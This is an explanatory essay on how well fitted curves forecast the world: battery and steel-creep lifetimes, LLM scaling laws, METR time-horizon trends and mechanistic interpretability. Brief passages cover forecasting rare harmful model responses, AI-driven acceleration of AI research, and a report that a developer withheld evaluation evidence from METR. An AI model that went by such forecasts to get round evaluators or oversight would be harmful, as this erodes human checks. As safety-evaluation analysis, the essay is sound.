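Fitting a curve to capacity could not have done this, because after 100 cycles the typical cell's capacity had risen 0.2%. The voltage curve changes earlier because it responds to processes inside the cell that have not yet reduced its capacity. Knowledge of batteries therefore helped the researchers choose what to measure, even though the model has no equations for ageing.

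The study did not test an electrochemical model on the same cells, so it does not show that curve fitting predicts better than a mechanistic model. All the cells were also of one type and failed fairly quickly under fast charging. A car battery that ages over ten years of mild use may fail through a different process, or have a different chemistry and voltage curve, and then there would be no reason to expect the fitted relation to hold. Anyone applying the relation to other batteries would need to test it on those batteries first and probably refit it.

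### When steel begins to fail in a different way

Hot metal under a steady load slowly stretches until it breaks, a process called creep. Engineers design power-station pipes using the stress that steel can withstand for 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years. Tests of that length are rare, so they run shorter ones at higher temperatures and stresses and extrapolate, often with the Larson–Miller formula:

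T × (log t + C) = a value that depends only on stress

T is the temperature in kelvin, t is the time to rupture in hours, log is the base-10 logarithm, and C is a fitted constant. The formula assumes that a short life at a high temperature corresponds to a long life at a lower one.

This has failed for steels with about 9% chromium, such as Grade 91. Yaguchi, Kanai and Tamura (2025) report in *Temperature dependence of creep rupture life of long-term serviced Grade 91 steel* that steam leaked from welded joints in Grade 91 pipes after about 65,000 hours, and in pipes of a related steel after about 33,000 hours. Japanese organisations have reviewed the long-term strength of these steels about every five years since 2005, and have lowered the allowable stress each time.

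Kimura, Taniuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Creep data sheet for 9Cr-1Mo-V-Nb steel tubes, plates and pipe*, analysed 452 ruptures in Grade 91 steel. They fitted the data separately above and below half the yield stress. Above roughly that point, the metal deforms permanently as soon as it is loaded, while below it, the slow movement of atoms changes the steel's internal structure and weakens it. The best-fitting C was 31.2 at high stress and 20.5 at low stress.

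If a sample breaks after 1,000 hours at 650°C, the formula predicts a life at 600°C under the same stress of about 91,000 hours with C = 31.2, but only about 22,000 with C = 20.5. Short tests mostly use high stresses, so fitting the formula to them tends to give the larger constant and the longer forecast.

Single curves fitted to all the data gave a 100,000-hour strength at 600°C of 83 to 87 megapascals (MPa), whereas the split fit gave 78. By the split formula, a steel carrying 87 MPa would last only about 60,000 hours rather than 100,000. The single curves also tended to overestimate the lives of the longest-lasting samples. However, Kimura and colleagues judged the methods on the same data used to fit them, and a fit in two parts has more freedom to match those data. Evidence that the steel changes in different ways at high and low stress supports the split independently of the fit. The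 researchers used knowledge of the mechanism to decide which tests belonged together, but both methods still estimated lifetimes by regression.

Researchers still disagree about whether temperature affects a steel differently as it ages. Yaguchi and colleagues tested Grade 91 steel taken from power stations, including welded joints that had been in use for about 117,000 hours. Between 600 and 700°C, they found a steady relation between temperature and life. C was between 18 and 21 for the steel itself and between 16 and 21 for welds, and it hardly depended on stress. These values are close to the 20.5 that Kimura and colleagues found at low stress. One possible explanation is that the old steel had already gone through the structural changes that make short tests on new steel misleading.

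## How well do scaling laws and trend lines forecast what AI can do?

Developers of large language models face much the same problem as the engineers who test steel. They can run many small experiments but very few at full size, so they fit a curve to the small ones and extend it. The curve usually predicts the training loss, and it has predicted it well. It is harder to predict which tasks the finished model can do.

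### A formula for the loss

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average, over many tokens, of:

−ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A token that the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6. A model that gave every correct token a chance of about 14% would have a loss of 1.94.

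Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The scaling law they fitted is:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is from limited training. The formula is phenomenological, although researchers have proposed mechanisms inside the network that could explain it.

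The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, they give:

loss = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these constants were wrong. The team, from the research group Epoch AI, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published figure and fitted the same formula again:

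loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97. The original fitting program stopped before it found the best values, as a lead author on Hoffmann's paper confirmed. Rounding b to 0.28 also made the fit worse. Confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The two sets of constants give losses for Chinchilla that differ by less than 0.04, but they imply different optimal model sizes. Doubling the parameters takes about as much extra computing as doubling the data. Under the published constants, doubling Chinchilla's data would reduce the loss by 0.029 and doubling its parameters by only 0.018, so the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. Under the corrected constants, either change would reduce the loss by about 0.017, so the balance was already right. Besiroglu and colleagues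 put the best ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Chinchilla used, while the original fit implied about 70. In the SIR example, two sets of rates likewise matched the same early cases but implied different peaks.

The fits also diverge far from the data. With unlimited parameters and text, one predicts a loss of 1.69 and the other 1.82. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on a collection of training runs called Farseer. The formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it, and about four times as large when the fit used only part of the runs. A newer formula reduced the error far outside the range by 84% when the fit used only part of the runs, but by only 6% in the first case.

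Hoffmann's advice to increase parameters and data in equal proportion has held up better than the fitted constants. Two of the three methods behind that advice did not use the faulty fit, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it still held. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that differences in training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to quite different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work.

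### Forecasts made before training

Chinchilla tested a forecast. Hoffmann's fits implied that Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, was about four times too large for the computing it used. The team therefore trained Chinchilla, a smaller model, on more text with the same amount of computing. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The corrected formula gives the two models losses that differ by only 0.03.

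OpenAI made a longer extrapolation for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. It fitted a simpler law, in which loss depends on the total computing C:

loss = c + a × C^b, with b negative

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on code kept out of the training data by fitting a curve to results from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using results from that run, and the forecast closely matched the actual loss.

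OpenAI also forecast what share of short programming problems GPT-4 would solve, based on models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI made these forecasts in advance, but it chose which ones to publish.

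OpenAI's report also gives an example where a trend pointed the wrong way. In one test, models must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

### Why abilities are harder to forecast than loss

The loss is an average over a vast number of predictions, so gains and setbacks on particular kinds of text largely cancel out. A test score depends on a much narrower set of predictions, and often on whether an entire answer is right.

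In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which larger models had but nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, which lacked them. On tasks such as arithmetic, performance stayed close to zero or to random guessing across a wide range of model sizes, then rose sharply.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a problem has a five-digit answer, and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

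chance of a fully correct answer = p⁵

If p, the model's accuracy per digit, rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The model improves steadily, but someone who counts only perfect answers sees an ability appear. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests occurred under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

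This explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's loss fell below a threshold, even when they used a smoother score. The jump in perfect answers also still matters, because four correct digits are of little use to someone who needs the whole sum to be right. Forecasters do best to predict the smooth quantity first and then convert it into the score.

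Converting a model's loss into a score is difficult for multiple-choice tests, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2025 with five families of models and twelve tests. The probability that a model gives to the correct answer is closely related to the loss and improves fairly predictably with more computing. To turn this probability into a score, testers first compare it with the probabilities of the listed wrong answers, then record only whether the correct answer came out highest. Schaeffer and colleagues found that each of these steps weakened the relation between computing and performance.

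For example, a model might give the correct answer a probability of 3% and the most tempting wrong answer 4%, with most of the rest going to text that isn't among the options. If a larger model gives them 6% and 7%, it has doubled the probability of the correct answer but still picks the wrong one. If it gives them 6% and 5%, it picks the right one. A forecaster therefore also needs to predict the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers, and the loss contains little information about those.

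Even so, the two-step approach can work. Before training its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, Meta extrapolated how the probability the model assigned to correct answers on a science test would change with the amount of computing used in training. It then converted that probability into a percentage of questions answered correctly, using an S-shaped curve fitted partly to older models. The forecast covered a 10,000-fold increase in computing and was only slightly too low.

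Broader surveys show that such successes are far from guaranteed. In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI tested extrapolations to models with ten times as much computing. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average over a set of difficult tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published data on 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. Seemingly harmless changes, such as using different text to measure the loss, could alter the trend completely.

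### How long a task can AI complete?

Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its size, training data or computing power. Another approach plots the performance of the best available models against their release dates and extends the line. The best-known example comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person.

METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model usually attempts every task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve, which can be written as:

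chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and s sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fitted value h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. With h = 2 hours and s = 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, which is usually much less.

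METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. The best model then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. METR extrapolated that in under five years, AI agents would independently complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. It added that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a later commentary, points out that only six data points supported this.

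The table extends both rates from 50 minutes in February 2025. For the faster rate, it uses four months, the middle of the range. The GPT-5 estimate comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the estimates for the two Claude models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last estimate comes from The Information, as reported by Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

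| Model | Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.5 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.7 hours | 6.7 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 6.7 hours | 32 hours | about a work week |

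METR's latest estimate, published in November 2026, was about six times what the seven-month trend predicted. The four-month trend came much closer, but that is partly hindsight, because the original range of three to five months allowed for anything from 15 to 107 hours by then. METR also changed its set of tasks twice over this period, so the rows don't all use the same test.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat under 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up. She gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. A work week is about 40 hours, so the November estimate is near the top of her range with a month to go. By March she had written that her forecasts looked much too conservative.

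The individual estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was as wide as 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though the results were consistent with the trend. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

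The doubling time is more dependable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and the analysis could not test for this. METR (2026) found a smaller problem in its own method, and correcting it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less.

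The unit of measurement also affects the shape of the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have made progress look faster while models' horizons were in that range. It can't explain the faster growth since early 2025, when the best models already had horizons beyond 30 minutes.

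A similar trend appears in WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon doubles every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, about three times METR's for the same model, so the growth rate seems to transfer between tests better than the horizon itself.

This kind of growth cannot continue forever, but METR chose not to fit a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. Data from before a slowdown, like early case counts in an epidemic, barely constrain the final level.

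### When training methods change

Anyone who extrapolates a fitted trend assumes that developers will keep working in roughly the same way, or at least keep finding improvements at the same rate. Forecasting with a scaling law requires a narrower assumption, that the large model will use the same training method as the small ones.

The first widely used scaling law for language models, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, shows how a detail of training can distort a fit. It implied that developers with ten times as much computing power should make a model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both about 3.2 times. They trace much of the disagreement to the learning rate. This sets how much each batch of text changes the network, and developers usually lower it during training. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every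 model, so results taken partway through a run came before the learning rate had fallen. This made training on less text look worse than it was, and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

The mistake was expensive because GPT-3, Gopher and several other large models were each trained on 168 to 300 billion tokens, regardless of their size, when by Hoffmann's analysis they should have been smaller and trained on far more text. Kaplan's law closely fitted the experiments it was based on, so checking the fit would not have revealed the mistake.

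Reinforcement learning has since changed training more fundamentally. A model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answers. Hoffmann's formula has no term for reinforcement learning. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how well the model imitates text, and two models with the same loss can have very different abilities if only one has had this further training.

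The effect on METR's trend was a steeper slope, not a sudden jump. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had seen fairly compelling arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would produce very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours. Progress did speed up, but by less than the causal argument suggested, and the recent trend was the better guide over those few months.

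*METR Time Horizons* also attributes the faster growth, about tenfold a year, to reinforcement learning. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because spending on reinforcement learning can grow faster than total spending only until it is a large share of the total. This mechanistic argument is sensible, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

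AI systems may now be speeding up their own development, which would make growth faster than exponential. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

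### The case against extrapolation

METR's trend covers tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The November update also included work that requires judgement, and models did much worse on that work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

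Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real jobs. He converted scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons at 80% success, and got 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. Data on how staff use AI implied horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

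The difference in level is less damaging than it looks, because METR never claimed that its horizons applied to all work and expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of task. The 80% threshold is also very sensitive to requests that fail for reasons other than length. If 15% of requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, a model has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The slower growth is a more serious objection, because it would mean that models improve more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, but five months of data from one company can't establish that.

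Epoch AI's own tests support Naam's general point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index. Epoch therefore could not have used even a perfect forecast of the index to determine whether a model could do its work to that standard.

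In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, makes the different objection that trends lead people to expect too little. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but there is no trend to extend for tasks it can't do at all. He recommends reasoning from how difficult a task is and what resources it needs, using the human brain as proof that a certain amount of resources is enough.

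Erdil assumes that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over the billion seconds up to the age of 30, that comes to 10²⁴ operations of training, which the largest AI systems had passed about two years before he wrote. In his view, developers still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, an upper limit he takes from thermodynamics, and people had so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. Erdil assumes that each further tenfold increase is equally likely to bring success. He expects a thousandfold increase by 2030, which is three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten and gives a chance of about 20%. He halves this for uncertainty about the model, to get a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but thinks the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

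The answer depends heavily on the upper limit. If evolution's search had needed only 10³⁵ operations, the same arithmetic starting from 10³⁰ would give 60% before the discount. The calculation is closer to a mechanistic model than METR's line is, because each quantity in it stands for something real, but nobody can measure the most important one.

Erdil's historical evidence is stronger. In 2013 Frey and Osborne predicted that computers would be most useful where programmers could specify the problem, but within a decade neural networks were doing many tasks that nobody knew how to write rules for. Economists then described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper, shortly before it began to generate text and images. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do omitted programming, mathematics and answering questions. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked experts how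 far AI had come in the previous 20 years and extrapolated from their answers that it would take a century or more to reach human level.

Most of these forecasters assumed that future AI would resemble the AI they knew. Only Hanson extended a rate of progress, and he based it on experts' impressions rather than test results. The examples are therefore stronger evidence against judging by present abilities than against fitting a curve to measurements. Horizons did grow faster than METR's 2025 trend predicted, as Erdil would expect, but AI already had some competence in software. Forecasting from resources has less of a track record. The best-known such forecast, made by Ray Kurzweil in 1999, combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the falling cost of chips and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

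## Can knowledge of a network's circuits predict its behaviour?

Scaling laws and trend lines describe a network by its size, training and test scores. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look inside the network for circuits, which are groups of components that work together. If they knew what a network computes, they might be able to forecast behaviour that has not yet appeared in any trend.

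Knowledge of a circuit might explain behaviour a trained network has already shown. It might also predict how that network will respond to untested inputs, or even what a larger network will be able to do before anyone trains it. Explaining past behaviour well is only weak evidence of being able to predict new behaviour. For example, the bell curve for AIDS closely fitted six years of cases, then badly underestimated the epidemic.

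### How researchers find and test a circuit

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. A circuit is usually a small subset of these parts and the connections between them.

The basic way to find one is activation patching. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Researchers run the model on this sentence and on a second one with the names changed. They then rerun the first sentence, but replace one attention head's output with its output from the second run:

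effect of a component = score in the normal run − score with the component's output replaced

The score might measure how much more likely the model is to output "Mary" than "John". If it falls from 3.0 to 1.2 when researchers replace one head's output, and only to 2.9 when they replace another's, the first head matters much more. Repeating this test on the connections between components gives a map of the circuit. Large networks have too many connections to test individually, so researchers often estimate all the effects at once from the network's gradients, which is much faster but less accurate.

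Researchers test a proposed circuit by removing it to see whether the behaviour disappears, then disabling everything else to see whether the behaviour remains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. Networks often have several routes to the same answer, and parts outside the circuit may handle unusual cases.

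These tests provide stronger evidence than correlations because researchers change the network and observe the effect. On their own, though, they support an explanation only for the inputs tested. Barez and colleagues propose a more demanding check, in which people predict a network's behaviour on new inputs with and without the explanation. The gain in accuracy would correspond to a forecast's skill over a baseline.

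### The network that learned modular addition

Modular addition works like a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count restarts at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

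The network soon memorised the training pairs but still failed on the others. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network added. It turned each number into positions on several circles, combined the rotations, and gave each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of five waves:

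score of c = sum over k of (weight of wave k) × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The values of k were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At the correct answer, every cosine equals 1 and the waves reinforce each other. At other answers they partly cancel. The evidence for this is unusually good for an explanation of a trained network. When the researchers deleted every wave except these five from the network's output, its error fell by 70%, and deleting any one of the five raised the error considerably.

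The researchers then went back to earlier stages of training and measured the network's error with only the five waves and its error without them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network's test results hardly changed, but it relied more and more on those waves. Accuracy jumped later, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

This would not have worked as a forecast, because the researchers needed the finished network to know which five waves to track. They also say they could not predict when the jump would happen. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all evidence that changes inside a network give early warning of new behaviour is also retrospective.

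Knowing one network's circuit also doesn't let us predict what another will learn. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work in which transformers learned modular addition by one of two algorithms, called Clock and Pizza. Modular addition belongs to a broader class of problems called group operations. Barez and colleagues report that researchers published one explanation of networks trained on group operations in 2023, a rival in 2024, and a third in 2025 that showed both to be incomplete.

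A theory of why grokking happens has done better at prediction. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that a memorising circuit competes with a general one, and that weight decay favours whichever needs smaller weights to do the job. Suppose memorising needs one unit of weight per training example, and the general algorithm needs 2,000 units however many examples there are. The general algorithm then needs less weight than memorising 3,000 examples, but more than memorising 1,000. A network that has already learned to add should therefore lose the ability if its training continues on only 1,000 examples.

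Varma and colleagues observed this reversal, which they call ungrokking. They also found that networks could end up with only partial accuracy on unseen cases, as the theory implies when the two circuits are about equally efficient. In all, they confirmed four new predictions. Extending a curve of test accuracy would have given no reason to expect a network to lose its ability to add. This is the clearest success for mechanistic prediction among the small cases, although it concerns how training changes a small network, not what a larger one could do.

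### Induction heads

If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a language model will probably continue with "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes the circuit responsible, which has two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the next position. The second, the induction head, uses this information to find the token that followed the earlier "cat", and makes the model more likely to repeat it.

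The rule doesn't depend on which words repeat, so it should also apply to sequences of random tokens unlike anything in the training text. It does, which confirms a modest prediction about new inputs.

Induction heads form in a short phase of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in these models. In the same phase, the models become much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. One-layer models can't form induction heads and don't show the jump in in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier than before.

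That experiment is good evidence that the circuit causes the improvement in small models. For large ones, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations to support their hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and later work has weakened that hypothesis. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that learning a task from a few examples in the prompt depends mostly on a different group, function vector heads. Learning from examples is a narrower ability than the one Olsson and colleagues measured, so this finding doesn't directly contradict their hypothesis. Still, someone who had extended the small-model explanation to large models would have wrongly expected induction heads to matter most for this kind of learning.

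Researchers can now estimate when induction heads will form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula:

training tokens before induction heads form = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of text sequences in each training update, and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million training tokens for batches of 16 and about 407 million for batches of 512. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

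This is about as close as anyone has come to forecasting when a larger network will form a particular circuit. But the formula is a fitted curve with no term for how the circuit works, and Aoyama and colleagues compared it with training runs that had already finished. It also applies only to a circuit that researchers had already found.

The same study comes closer to a mechanism in its experiments on training data, in which Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text and varied how often tokens recurred and how often the same token followed them again. When 10% of tokens had appeared earlier in the sequence, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time or less. This makes sense because a copying circuit is only useful if copying gives the right answer often enough.

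*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the training of a very small model with 19 quantities. Three of them make up the induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the circuit formed in much the same way, and slightly sooner. Equations for three quantities are much easier to run forward than equations for a whole network, but nobody has shown that the training of a full-sized language model can be simplified this well.

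### Proofs and estimates compared with testing

The obvious baseline for predicting a trained network's behaviour is to run it on a sample of inputs and count the results. Researchers have tried to compete with this baseline in two lines of work.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used circuits to prove minimum levels of accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copy whatever they attend to.

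There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. A shorter proof uses the circuit to treat many inputs together and takes the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. The table shows averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the network into its main paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
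| Also use how each path works | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than checking every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The drop is much larger for the third proof. Small unexplained errors mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up. Gross and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to using such proofs, and it would probably get worse in networks with more layers.

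Ordinary testing gives a far more precise estimate than the proof. If a network is right 99.92% of the time, a test on 10,000 random inputs will typically measure that to within 0.03 percentage points. The proof's advantage is that an unlucky sample can't make it wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that such proofs can also be used to grade explanations, because a more faithful account of the circuit gives a tighter guarantee.

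The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate what a network does on average without running it. The Center's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, says that an explanation of the network could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, provided an algorithm could use it. The Center conjectures that such an algorithm can always estimate the average at least as accurately as running the network on sampled inputs, with the same amount of computing, if it is also given information about how training produced the network.

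The Center is most interested in rare failures, which sampling tends to miss. In an October talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described experiments on transformers with one to four layers. Extrapolating from the networks' internal activity beat simple random sampling, but the best methods still relied on running the networks on inputs chosen to make the rare event more likely.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer success on simpler networks, which have no attention heads, just layers of up to 256 neurons with random weights. A single neuron illustrates the idea. It outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If its inputs follow a standard bell curve, its average output can be calculated as exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging its outputs on 100 random inputs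 instead would typically miss by about 0.06.

For a whole network, the method calculates the mean, spread and correlations of the neurons' outputs in one layer, then uses these to calculate the same quantities for the next layer. More detailed versions also track how far the outputs depart from a bell curve.

With two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. With four layers, that error was 10 to 100 times lower than sampling's. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, its error was under 30%. Sampling with a similar amount of arithmetic would test 5,695 inputs and almost always find no cases.

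These are real predictions about inputs that nobody ran through the network, and they beat measurement. But the networks were untrained, and a network with random weights has no useful abilities to predict. The version with four hidden layers has about 328,000 weights, and Chinchilla has about 200,000 times as many. The advantage is counted in arithmetic operations, but the current program spends most of its running time on other steps.

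When Wu and colleagues used the method to train one network to imitate another, it worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stopped being random. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Center compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, which it has yet to extend to trained networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists what is missing, including tools that identify the structure training adds to the weights.

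Curve fitting can already forecast rare behaviour in real language models. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 method that measures how likely a model is to give a harmful response to each of a small sample of requests. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the sample grows, which allows forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests. These forecasts could fail if an unusual request triggers a separate mechanism. The Center hopes to catch such cases, but its estimators don't yet work on real language models.

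### Theories that explain scaling laws

Some theories try to explain a network's overall error from simple assumptions about what it learns, without mapping individual circuits. Barez and colleagues describe one such theory, the quantisation model of Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023). It assumes that a language model learns many separate skills, each perhaps quite suddenly. Because predicting text requires some skills much more often than others, the sudden gains come at different times and the total loss falls smoothly.

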